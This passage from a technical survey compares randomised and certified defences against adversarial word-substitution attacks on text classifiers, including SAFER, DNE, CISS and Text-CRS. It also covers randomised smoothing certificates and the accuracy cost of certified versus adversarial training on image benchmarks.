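SAFER gained 46.8 points with no change in clean accuracy. Its random copies differ only slightly, so nearly all of them vote for the same label. Suppose a substitution reduces the average probability of the correct label from 95% to 70%. The averaged score shows this drop, but almost every copy may still vote for the correct label. The attack then detects no progress and leaves the word unchanged, although two or three such substitutions together might have changed the prediction.

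With 90% of the words hidden, the copies differ much more and their votes probably agree less. The vote share then gives the attacker more information, which would explain why voting added only ten points.

A system that returns only votes is harder to attack, so the higher test score has some practical meaning. But the score measures how hard it is to find harmful texts with TextFooler, and most of those texts probably still exist. Li and colleagues suspect that voting defences score well partly because researchers lack effective attacks on them, and they recommend testing with averaged scores.

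They did not run this comparison on DNE. DNE's original rule gives confident copies more weight but still averages probabilities, so it probably hides less from an attacker than a vote would.

### Synonyms that the defender did not expect

Defences were much more accurate under attack when they used the attacker's synonym list. On AG News under TextFooler, DNE had 44.9% accuracy with the attacker's list and 28.7% with its own. Switching from the attacker's list to their own lowered SAFER's accuracy from 46.6% to 31.8% and that of Dong and colleagues' defence from 39.0% to 28.2%.

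Randomness does not explain this loss, since Dong and colleagues' defence lost 11 points without using any at prediction. All three defences train on a particular list of substitutions, which only partly overlapped with the attackers' list. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list were also in the attackers' vocabulary, and for those words, 73% of the defenders' synonyms were on the attackers' list. IBP would have a similar problem, because its certificates cover only the synonyms it was given.

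In Zhou and colleagues' own TextFooler test, which also used unfamiliar synonyms, DNE was far ahead of adversarial training on AG News. But they published only the lead, not the scores, so DNE could have done well or just less badly than adversarial training. In the benchmark, where all defences used BERT, adversarial data augmentation beat DNE by 9.9 points on AG News under the same attack. DNE still led by 9.0 points on IMDB, so its advantage with unfamiliar synonyms seems to depend on the network and the dataset.

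### Attackers who can try again

Most tests give each altered input one chance. If a randomised classifier labels an input correctly with probability $p$ on each run, it labels it correctly on all of $N$ independent runs with probability

$$p^N$$

A randomised classifier that is right 99% of the time on an altered text has only a 37% chance of being right 100 times in a row. An attacker can exploit this just by resubmitting the same text, without gradients, scores or search. A deterministic classifier that gets the text right once will always get it right.

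Voting reduces the danger but does not remove it. Suppose there are two labels and each random copy is correct with probability 0.8. A majority vote over 16 copies, with ties broken at random, is wrong about 0.4% of the time. An attacker who tries 100 times therefore has about a 35% chance of succeeding at least once.

Lucas and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 photographs by comparing the usual version of randomised smoothing with one that reuses the same random noise for every prediction. The usual version became less robust than the fixed one as the number of attempts grew, even with 100 noisy copies per prediction. This matters most where attackers can keep trying, as with a spam filter that accepts any number of messages. If the operator blocks a sender after a few failures, accuracy on a single attempt is closer to the right measure.

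### Can randomness help at all?

Randomness can help in principle. Suppose two classifiers each misclassify one altered version of a positive review, but not the same version. An attacker who knows which classifier is running can always cause an error. If the defender picks one of the two at random for each prediction, the attacker has to choose a version without knowing which classifier will run, and succeeds only half the time.

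Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) model attack and defence as a zero-sum game in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They prove that the game has no stable pair of strategies when both sides are deterministic, and that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one can outperform it. Their randomised classifier kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

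The same theory can be used to ask when a deterministic classifier does as well as a randomised one, and Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues returned to the role of randomness in 2023. With two labels, a short calculation gives an answer. Let $p(\tilde{x})$ be the probability that the randomised classifier calls version $\tilde{x}$ of a review positive. Against a positive review, the best attack uses the version with the lowest $p$ and succeeds with probability $1 - \min p$. Against a negative review, it uses the version with the highest $p$ and succeeds with probability $\max p$.

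Now build a deterministic classifier $h_t$ that calculates $p(\tilde{x})$ and answers "positive" whenever it is at least $t$. An attack on a positive review succeeds only if $\min p < t$. If $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this is again $1 - \min p$. For a negative review, the chance is again $\max p$. Writing $R$ for robust accuracy and $h_{\text{rand}}$ for the randomised classifier, this gives

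$$\int_0^1 R(h_t)\, dt = R(h_{\text{rand}})$$

The deterministic classifiers are on average exactly as robust as the randomised one, so at least one of them must be as robust or more so. In the example with two classifiers, $p$ never falls below 0.5 for the positive review, so any threshold up to 0.5 classifies every version of it correctly.

This does not contradict Pinot and colleagues, because a random mixture may beat one deterministic classifier while a different deterministic classifier may match the mixture. The classifier that matches the mixture is harder to run because it needs the exact probability over all random draws. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes a general method for removing the randomness from a robust classifier while keeping its performance.

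The easiest way to remove randomness is to reuse the same random numbers for every prediction. Lucas and colleagues did this to three randomised image defences, then attacked the fixed and random versions of each. Both versions of randomised smoothing were equally robust once it averaged its predictions over about five noisy copies of an image. A defence that uses an energy-based model to clean up noisy images also scored almost the same in both versions.

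The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Switching between two patterns gave 83%, and switching among three matched the result with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from removing the noise. The 21-point gap between fresh and fixed noise has at least two possible explanations. Changing the pattern may disrupt the attack's step-by-step search, or a single known pattern may be a real weakness an attacker can exploit.

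### What makes a test credible

A credible test of a randomised defence has to attack the randomness directly. The tester should average scores or gradients over many random draws, and increase the number of draws until accuracy stops falling. If the defence returns votes, the tester should also attack the underlying scores. The tester should report how many attempts the attacker had for each input and how many wrong answers counted as a success. Lucas and colleagues also recommend testing a deterministic version of the defence, because a large gap between the two versions can be a sign that noise is hindering the attack.

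A tester can check a gradient attack against a brute-force search. An image has too many dimensions to search completely, but the tester can choose one to six directions and try a grid of points along them. The gradient attack then searches the same small region. If it misses adversarial points that the grid search finds, the defence is probably preventing the gradient attack from finding them.

Lucas and colleagues tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that others had already broken. They pooled the vulnerable images found by all the methods and calculated the share each had found. On an undefended network, one run of the gradient attack found 92% of them and ten runs found all of them. On the defended network, one run found 63% and twenty runs found 91%, while the grid found 95%. For text, an exhaustive check of short sentences could serve the same purpose as the grid.

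Jung and Szyller look for weaknesses that an average score can conceal. They take 1% of the training images, choosing those likely to be near the boundary between two labels, and turn them into "canaries" by giving each the most plausible wrong label. After training, they check which canaries the network has learned to mislabel, then search for a small change that restores the true label.

On a CIFAR-10 network trained with standard adversarial training, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.8% of correctly classified test images, while the canary attack restored the true label for 91.1% of the canaries the network had learned. MART and TRADES, two other forms of adversarial training, had similar robust accuracy (52.7% and 49.8%) but very different canary results (88.6% and 64.3%).

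These percentages do not estimate how often an attack would succeed on ordinary images. Jung and Szyller deliberately chose fragile images and mislabelled them, and an attack may change a network's prediction more easily when the network has learned a false label than when it has learned a true one. They ran the audit only on images. It also requires retraining, so it tests a training method rather than a finished model. It is mainly useful for revealing differences between defences that perform similarly in standard tests.

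Jung and Szyller also audited two certified defences, randomised smoothing and a variant of IBP. They restored the true label in 27% and 32% of the learned canaries respectively, but never with a change small enough for the certificate to cover. With randomised smoothing, the average size of the certified region was 0.449 for ordinary images and only 0.061 for canaries, so the canaries' fragility could be seen from the certificates before running any attack.

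## Randomised defences that do carry a guarantee

DNE has no bound because nothing limits how far a substitution can shift its random vote. Other randomised defences use noise chosen so that the defender can calculate such a limit. The general method is randomised smoothing, and its best-known theorem comes from image classification.

### How noise limits a change in the vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of an image. If $f$ is the network and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, the smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

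$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

An attacker who changes $x$ to $x+\delta$ moves the centre of a cloud of noisy images. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The network gives a noisy image the same label whichever cloud it came from, so the vote cannot change much.

To find the worst case, Cohen and colleagues consider every network that gives the correct label a share $p_A$ of the vote. The attack does most damage to a network with a straight boundary at right angles to $\delta$, where all the wrong answers lie on the side the attacker moves towards. For this network the share falls to

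$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\|\delta\|_2$ is the length of the change, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90% of noisy copies get the correct label. After an attack of length 0.4, at least 68.5% of noisy copies will still get the correct label, regardless of the network used.

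With $p_B$ as the share of the runner-up, the label cannot change for any attack shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

In the example, $R$ is 0.64. The formula uses only vote shares, so it applies to networks far too deep for IBP. No larger radius can be certified from vote shares alone, because for any attack longer than $R$, some network with the same shares changes its label.

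### How many samples a certificate needs

The exact vote shares are unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the leading label, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower limit on its share. The resulting certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

The number of copies limits the certified radius. Even if all $n$ copies agree, the strongest conclusion at error rate $\alpha$ is that the true share is at least $\alpha^{1/n}$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, this gives the following limits.

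| Copies, all agreeing | Lower limit on the share | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64.9% | 0.38σ |
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 5,000 | 99.86% | 2.99σ |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.81σ |

Predicting a label takes far fewer noisy copies than certifying it. On ImageNet, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and a certificate took 110 seconds. But the certificate applies to $g$, the majority vote over all possible noise, and a vote among 100 copies can differ from it. The prediction procedure therefore abstains when the vote is close. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

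A change inside the certified radius cannot give another label the majority, but an attacker can use one to bring the vote so close to even that the system abstains most of the time.

### SAFER: overlapping lists of words

Text has no natural equivalent of slightly changing every pixel, so SAFER (Ye et al.) replaces every word with a random word from a list and takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions on many such copies. The list is separate from the attacker's synonym set and usually longer.

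When an attacker replaces "funny" with "comical", SAFER draws from the list for "comical" instead. If the two lists share 98 of their 100 words, then 98% of the draws are equally likely either way. Only the other 2% can change the vote. For word $w$ with list $P_w$ and synonym set $S_w$, the guaranteed overlap is the smallest that any synonym leaves:

$$o_w = \min_{w' \in S_w} \frac{|P_w \cap P_{w'}|}{|P_w|}$$

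SAFER draws each word independently, so the overlaps multiply. If the attacker may change every word, the share of any label can move by at most

$$d = 1 - \prod_{i} o_{w_i}$$

In the worst case the correct label loses $d$ and the runner-up gains $d$. SAFER therefore certifies a correct prediction if $p_A - p_B > 2d$.

If a text has ten replaceable words, each with an overlap of 98%, then $d = 1 - 0.98^{10} = 0.183$. If the correct label leads by 90% to 10%, an attacker can at worst narrow this to 71.7% against 28.3%, so the certificate holds. With thirty such words and the same vote, $d$ rises to 0.455 and $2d$ exceeds the lead of 0.8, so SAFER cannot certify the text.

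Certifying a long review requires almost perfect overlap between synonym lists. With 100 replaceable words, even a unanimous vote certifies the review only if the overlaps average more than 99.3%. SAFER achieves such high overlap by building its lists from chains of synonyms. If a word's chain contains at most 100 words, the whole chain is its list, so every word in the chain has the same list and substitutions among them cannot affect the vote. In longer chains, each word's list contains only the 100 nearest words, so the lists can differ.

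The vote shares are again estimates. With $C$ possible labels and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, Ye and colleagues subtract

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha) + \ln C}{2n}}$$

from the measured lead before they compare it with $2d$. They use 5,000 copies and an error rate of 1%, which costs 4.6 percentage points for two labels. The ten-word example would still pass.

### Why the published scores do not form a ranking

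On IMDB, Ye and colleagues report 87.35% certified accuracy for SAFER with BERT, against 79.74% for Jia and colleagues' IBP method with a CNN. SAFER with a CNN scored 81.16%, a lead of 1.4 points on 1,250 reviews, where sampling error alone could produce a gap of about three points. SAFER's main advantage on IMDB is therefore that it can use BERT. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, SAFER with a CNN had a larger lead, scoring 24.92% against 14.00% for IBP.

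The 79.74% is also higher than the 74.2% Jia and colleagues published for their CNN, but the synonym sets differ. Jia and colleagues used eight filtered neighbours per word, while Ye and colleagues allowed every word above a similarity threshold. Certified results for different substitution sets are not directly comparable, even when the method is the same.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* tested several methods on Jia and colleagues' synonym lists without the filter. SAFER with BERT fell to 69.20%, 18 points below its original score, and IBP fell to 68.60%. CISS, the defence the paper introduced, scored 76.45%. The table gives certified accuracy on IMDB in percent, including results from a later comparison by the developers of Text-CRS, another defence.

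| Experiment | IBP | SAFER | CISS | Text-CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, CNN | 79.74 | 81.16 | – | – |
| Ye and colleagues, BERT | – | 87.35 | – | – |
| CISS paper, Jia and colleagues' lists | 68.60 | 69.20 | 76.45 | – |
| Text-CRS paper, BERT, low noise | – | 86.4 | 84.8 | 89.6 |

CISS leads SAFER by seven points in one experiment and trails it by 1.6 in another. Comparisons are informative mainly within a row, and even those need care. The CISS paper lists 69.20% as both SAFER's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, and SAFER's two figures on a second dataset also match exactly. On each dataset, both figures may come from a single measurement.

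In making the case for DNE, Zhou and colleagues dismissed SAFER because their random-synonym version of it scored only 39.9% under the unfiltered genetic attack. But that version drew replacements from the attacker's own short synonym sets, while SAFER uses longer lists. With a CNN, SAFER's certified accuracy rose from 65.58% with at most 20 words per list to 81.16% with 100. The 69.20% on Jia and colleagues' lists comes from BERT, so it is not directly comparable with the CNN's 39.9%, but it suggests that the simplified version was a poor stand-in for SAFER.

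### Other kinds of noise

CISS combines smoothing with IBP. A shallow CNN first turns the review into a vector, and IBP calculates how far any combination of substitutions could move that vector. CISS then adds Gaussian noise to the vector and passes it to BERT. If the radius from Cohen and colleagues' formula is at least as large as the IBP distance, the prediction is guaranteed not to change, apart from sampling error. The IBP intervals never have to pass through BERT. Training adds a penalty when the distance comes too close to the radius, so the encoder learns to keep substitutions near one another.

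RanMASK hides random words in each copy of the text. Its proof needs no synonym list, because a hidden word cannot affect the copy, whatever the attacker replaced it with. If each word has a 90% chance of being hidden, changing five words affects at most $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$ of the copies, so a label with 95% of the vote would keep its majority. The certificate covers only a limited number of changed words, whereas SAFER can cover substitutions at every position. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) also object in *Text-CRS* that finding RanMASK's exact limit requires an impractical search.

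WordDP's guarantee also covers only a limited number of changed words. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) adapts differential privacy, which limits how much any one record in a database can affect published results, by treating the text as the database and each word as a record. With a privacy parameter $\epsilon$, changing the text within the word limit can multiply or divide a label's expected score by at most $e^{\epsilon}$. The prediction is guaranteed not to change if the leading label's expected score is more than $e^{2\epsilon}$ times the next highest. With two labels, the leading one needs more than 73% of the total score at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and more than 95% at $\epsilon = 1.5$.

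WordDP's proof may have a gap. WordDP draws its samples from texts within $L$ changes of the one it receives, so an attacker who alters the text also alters the pool of samples. The privacy argument depends on the pool being the same before and after the attack. The certifying condition also does not include $L$, so certifying forty substitutions requires no larger lead than certifying one. Unless the proof can account for the changing pool, the certificates may guarantee less than stated.

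WordDP's best-known score is 97.2% accuracy on attacked IMDB reviews, which Wang and colleagues list beside 82.3% for DNE and 72.2% for IBP. But WordDP's score counts only reviews whose original version it had certified, while the other two scores also include harder reviews. Even with this advantage, WordDP scored 71.9% on AG News, compared with 90.9% for DNE.

Text-CRS certifies robustness to four kinds of change, using a different kind of noise for each. It randomly replaces words with synonyms, favouring close ones, for synonym substitution, shuffles words within groups for reordering, adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors for insertion, and blanks out random words for deletion. The proofs for insertion and deletion also need shuffling, because both operations move the words that follow.

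With BERT and low noise, Text-CRS certified 92.2% of IMDB reviews against reordering, 90.8% against insertion and 91.4% against deletion. Zhang and colleagues do not state how large a change a certificate had to cover to count towards these scores, so the scores probably include certificates that cover very little. A reordering radius of 100 covers only rearrangements in which the words move by fewer than 100 places in total. It does not cover moving the last word of a 51-word text to the front, because that word moves 50 places and each of the other 50 words moves one. For insertion, a radius of 0.2 protected an LSTM against about 7% of random insertions drawn from each word's three nearest neighbours.

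The advertised 64-point lead over SAFER in certified accuracy is also misleading, because it is an average over five attacks that counts SAFER as zero on the four it was not built to certify. On the synonym attack, which SAFER was built to certify, the average lead is 1.5 points.

Work since 2025 has extended smoothing to larger language models. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and replaces them with similar ones, and *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletion at an adaptable rate. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a certificate for general kinds of noise, including random masking and replacement. Its method can also pass the noisy text through a model meant to repair it first.

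### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee's chance of error is probably its smallest drawback. At SAFER's 1% error rate, up to one in a hundred attempts to certify a fragile text could wrongly succeed, whereas IBP's certificates have no such error rate. But the number of copies SAFER needs grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate. Reducing the rate to one in a billion, with the same margin of 4.6 points, would take about 20,000 copies instead of 5,000.

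Computation is the larger problem. SAFER runs the network 5,000 times for each certificate, CISS 30,000 times and Text-CRS 100,000 times, while DNE makes a prediction from 16 copies. Wang and colleagues measured 230 seconds for SAFER to certify and classify an average IMDB review, and 6 seconds for WordDP. They attribute the slowness to calculating overlaps between word lists, part of which an operator could do in advance. Jia and colleagues' IBP method certified 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds.

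The number of copies also makes these defences hard to attack in a test. TextFooler needed 524 queries against an undefended CNN. Making that many queries against SAFER, at 5,000 copies per query, would mean running its network 2.6 million times for a single review. Zhou and colleagues cut the number of copies to 16 in their simplified version to make testing feasible.

Noise also lowers clean accuracy, as SAFER's results with a CNN on IMDB show. The columns give the maximum number of words in each replacement list, and the scores are percentages.

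| | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.47 | 88.48 | 88.09 | 84.83 | 67.54 |
| Certified accuracy | 65.58 | 77.32 | 81.16 | 79.98 | 65.13 |

Longer lists overlap more, so the gap between the two scores shrinks from 23 points to 2. But with 1,000 words per list, the replacements destroy so much meaning that both scores fall. At the best setting, SAFER loses very little clean accuracy to the extra noise, compared with the eight points that Jia and colleagues' CNN lost with IBP.

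That depends on replacing words with similar ones. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) smooths a classifier of combined text and images by replacing words uniformly at random. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.38% at a noise rate of 0.25, and to 3.81% at 0.5. When the attacker could only add a suffix, the noise could leave the original text unchanged, and accuracy at 0.5 was 88.84%, but such a certificate does not cover changes to the original text.

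Training can recover some of the lost accuracy. With strong Gaussian noise on IMDB, BERT scored 50%, no better than guessing. When Zhang and colleagues started from a model already trained with weak noise, accuracy reached 84%.

### What DNE would need

In 2020, Zhou and colleagues called DNE "a randomized smoothing method". The 2021 version says only "a randomized method", which is more accurate.

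SAFER's overlap argument does not apply directly to DNE, because the hulls of a word and its synonym generally share no volume. DNE could avoid this problem by mixing only a few words drawn at random from a SAFER-style list. With three words per mixture, the overlap at each position would be $0.98^3$, or about 94%, and it would be lower with more words. A text with ten replaceable words would then have the same $d$ as the thirty-word text in the earlier example, which SAFER could not certify.

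Adding Gaussian noise to the word vectors would let DNE use Cohen and colleagues' formula, but the guarantee would require a lot of noise. Suppose an attacker replaces 100 words and moves each vector by a distance $s$. The total change has length $10s$. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only $3.8\sigma$, so $\sigma$ would have to be at least $2.6s$. In 300 dimensions, the noise added to each word would then be about 45 times as long as the distance to its synonym. A network might still classify the review correctly, because the evidence is spread over many words, but its accuracy would probably suffer.

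DNE's confidence weighting does not by itself rule out a guarantee. Dividing by the total weight does not change which label wins, so each label's score can be treated as an average of numbers between fixed limits. The overlap theorem applies to any such average, not just to a count of votes. Using only 16 copies is a real obstacle, because SAFER's rule for sampling error would subtract 81 percentage points from the lead, compared with 4.6 points for 5,000 copies.

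CISS may have the most promising design. It uses IBP to limit the effect of substitutions in a shallow first stage, and smoothing after that. Its certified accuracy on IMDB is 76.45%, only about one point below DNE's score under the unfiltered genetic attack with a CNN and six points below DNE's score with an LSTM. This comparison assumes that CISS and DNE were tested on the same synonym lists, which seems likely.

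## The accuracy cost of certified training in image classification

IBP's loss of accuracy could be specific to word substitution, where the boxes around synonyms also contain many unrelated words. Image classification provides a check, because researchers have measured both kinds of defence there for longer. The usual threat model lets an attacker change each colour value by at most $\epsilon$. Colour values have 256 levels, so $\epsilon = 2/255$ allows two levels up or down and $\epsilon = 8/255$ allows eight. The allowed images form a box, so IBP's bounds are exact at the input and loosen only inside the network.

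Certified training still reduced accuracy substantially. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network that Gowal and colleagues trained with IBP in 2018 had a clean accuracy of 49.5% and a certified accuracy of 32.0%. A small convolutional network with ordinary training classifies about 91% of the same images correctly.

### Both kinds of training under the same attack

*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse et al., 2023) compares adversarial training with four forms of certified training. Two are versions of IBP, and the other two, CROWN-IBP and COAP, use tighter shapes than boxes for some or all of their bounds. The researchers measured every network's accuracy under AutoAttack, whether or not its predictions could be certified, so loose proofs cannot explain a lower score for certified training.

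Adversarial training usually gave higher accuracy than certified training, both on unaltered images and under attack. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 2/255 per colour value or to a similarly small total length, the best certified method trailed by up to 25 percentage points on unaltered images and up to 15 under attack. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the gaps reached 35 and 20 points. On MNIST's handwritten digits, they were at most 2 and 6 points, and the best certified network was more robust than the adversarially trained one under the per-pixel limit.

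One experiment largely rules out the possibility that adversarially trained networks scored higher only because AutoAttack missed their weaknesses. De Bartolomeis and colleagues restricted the attacker to a few random directions, one at a time, and a maximum distance along each, so that a search along each line gives the robust accuracy almost exactly. COAP still trailed adversarial training by up to 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and by up to 45 on an artificial task of telling points on a small sphere from points on a larger one around it.

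The gap widened when the attacker could move further and when the allowed directions lay closer to the shortest path to another class. On the artificial task, it also widened when the two spheres were closer together. De Bartolomeis and colleagues propose that all three factors act through unstable neurons, which are ReLUs whose input could be positive or negative within the allowed changes. A ReLU is easy to bound if the sign of its input is certain. If the input ranges from −1 to 1, the tightest convex shape around the ReLU's graph is a triangle. At an input of 0, the triangle allows outputs up to 0.5, although the real output is 0. More unstable neurons add more of this slack, which raises the loss in certified training even if the network is robust.

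### What tight bounds do to the network

Training can reduce the slack in interval bounds only by changing the network. Tight bounds limit the weights, and Mao and colleagues found that the size of the box used in training affects tightness more than the size of the changes the network is meant to withstand. This suggests that training with smaller boxes might recover some accuracy.

A later benchmark, *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), supports this for small changes. It retrained the main certified methods with the same network and verifier. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the networks with the loosest intervals had the highest certified accuracy, because a more precise method than IBP supplied the final proofs. At 8/255 the relationship was much less clear. IBP training also tends to switch neurons off permanently, and none of the newer methods avoided this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

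Training with tighter bounds than IBP's often works less well because the optimisation is harder. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović and Balunović (2021) attribute the difficulty to the continuity and sensitivity of the training loss. With many tighter bounds, a slight change in the weights can make the loss jump or change erratically. One exception is COAP, the tightest method that De Bartolomeis and colleagues tried, which did best on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

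### Mixing attacks with intervals

An attack underestimates the worst-case loss and IBP overestimates it, so a mixture of the two can come closer to the truth than either. Recent methods mix them in different ways. SABR first runs an attack to find a damaging version of the image, then applies IBP to a small box around that version instead of the full box. TAPS splits the network in two and uses IBP for the first part and an attack for the second, so that the two errors partly cancel. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

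$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is adversarial training, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is IBP. Researchers call a loss "expressive" if one parameter can move it continuously between these two ends. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, also tested Exp-IBP, an expressive loss that multiplies instead of adding:

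$$L = L_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$$

MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the IBP loss, while Exp-IBP takes a weighted product. The difference matters in deep networks, where the IBP loss can be enormous at the start of training. Suppose the attack loss is 1, the IBP loss is $10^{10}$ and $\alpha$ is 0.01. The average is about $10^8$, so the attack loss has almost no influence, but the product is only 1.26. On an 18-layer network at 8/255, Exp-IBP reached almost 20% certified accuracy using IBP bounds alone, while MTL-IBP reached practically none.

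These mixtures give up soundness during training to constrain the network less, as *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) notes. A separate verifier produces the certificates after training. The usual procedure, branch and bound, picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative. Each case has tighter bounds. If they are still too loose, the verifier splits another neuron, and continues until it has a proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

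Branch-and-bound verification often has a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image, whereas IBP takes about as long as two ordinary predictions. Newer training methods such as MTL-IBP and SABR depend heavily on this extra computation. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retrained several published configurations at 2/255 and checked them with CROWN, a faster verifier. Plain IBP certified 53.2% of the images, MTL-IBP 50.1% and SABR 46.3%. The published scores of MTL-IBP and SABR are about 63% with branch and bound. An operator who needs fast certificates may therefore be better off with plain IBP, though its clean accuracy is about 13 points lower.

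### Current figures for the same small network

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which trains a student network to give attacked images the same label probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives the unaltered ones. An interval bound propagation (IBP) loss on the student makes it certifiable.

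The table compares AD-CERT with the CTBENCH results on CIFAR-10. All the models are seven-layer convolutional networks trained only on the standard training images. PGD is the usual form of adversarial training, and EDAC is a newer one. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, in percent.

| Training | At 2/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.7 / 72.4 / about 0 | 78.7 / 35.9 / about 0 |
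| Adversarial (EDAC) | 89.2 / 72.4 / about 0 | 79.0 / 42.5 / about 0 |
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.1 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.5 / 35.3 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 65.6 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 36.1 / 35.3 |
| TAPS | 74.4 / 62.6 / 61.3 | 50.0 / 35.7 / 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 67.7 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 36.0 / 35.4 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 68.4 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 36.7 / 35.8 |

"About 0" is a rough estimate. The verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, which is statistically compatible with a certifiable share of up to 26%.

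At 2/255, the accuracy gap between certified training and PGD training is closing. IBP trails PGD training by 21 points on unaltered images and 16 under attack, while AD-CERT trails it by 9.5 and 4. For AD-CERT to be guaranteed more robust, a stronger attack would have to lower the PGD network's score by 7.3 points. This is possible but would be surprising for a standard adversarially trained network, since AutoAttack already combines several strong attacks.

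Certified training has made little progress at 8/255. Since 2018, certified accuracy has risen from 32.0% to 35.8% and clean accuracy from 49.5% to 53.7%. The five certified methods in the table are within 0.6 points of one another in certified accuracy, which is about the sampling error for 10,000 test images. The PGD-trained network scores only 35.9% under attack, so its true robust accuracy cannot exceed the IBP-trained network's by as much as a point. The case for PGD training over IBP at this strength therefore rests on its 30-point lead in clean accuracy. EDAC also has a clear lead under attack.

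SortNet, a different architecture that limits how quickly its output can change, did better at 8/255, reaching 40.4% certified and 54.8% clean accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues. At 2/255 its certified accuracy was only 56.9%, well below that of the newer interval-based methods. Part of the stagnation at 8/255 may therefore come from the kind of network that the interval-based methods train.

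Melis and colleagues also trained a student without the IBP loss, which gives a fairly direct measure of how much the loss reduces accuracy. At 2/255, this student had 88.6% clean accuracy and 73.6% accuracy under attack. With the IBP loss, these fell to 79.2% and 68.4%, drops of about nine and five points, but 65.1% of the images could be certified.

Comparing networks only by their accuracy under attack may slightly favour adversarial training. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues estimated how many neurons switch between active and inactive when an MNIST image changes slightly. At a radius of 0.1, IBP-trained networks had about a third as many such neurons as EDAC-trained ones. Fewer switches make the loss smoother, so a gradient attack is less likely to miss a weakness. An attack therefore probably finds a larger share of a certified network's failures, and the accuracy it measures should be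 closer to the true robust accuracy.

### The best adversarially trained networks

The gap looks much wider on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack and accepts submissions of stronger attacks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about twice AD-CERT's certified accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists their network in first place.

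That network is a 94-layer WideResNet trained on 300 million synthetic images. The CIFAR-10 training set contains only 50,000 images. The largest network in Bartoldson and colleagues' main scaling experiments, an 82-layer version of the same width, has 316 million parameters.

The choice between adversarial and certified training therefore accounts for only 6.7 of the 38 points between AD-CERT and the leader. EDAC, an adversarial training method, scores 42.5% with the same small network as AD-CERT and no extra images. The other 31.5 points separate EDAC from the leader, which is also adversarially trained.

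But certified training may not be able to use the same resources. Interval bounds loosen with depth, and De Palma and colleagues found that the initial IBP loss of an 18-layer network was more than $10^{10}$ times that of the five- and seven-layer networks. They could not train it with plain IBP using the usual settings. Synthetic images might help certified methods too, but the CTBENCH and AD-CERT experiments did not use any.

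Adversarial training will also stay below 100% robust accuracy as networks grow. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas that predict robustness from network size and the amount and quality of training data, and the predictions level off near 90%. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the leading network, because some no longer looked like their original class. Reaching 90% with current methods would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

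### When certified training improves accuracy under attack

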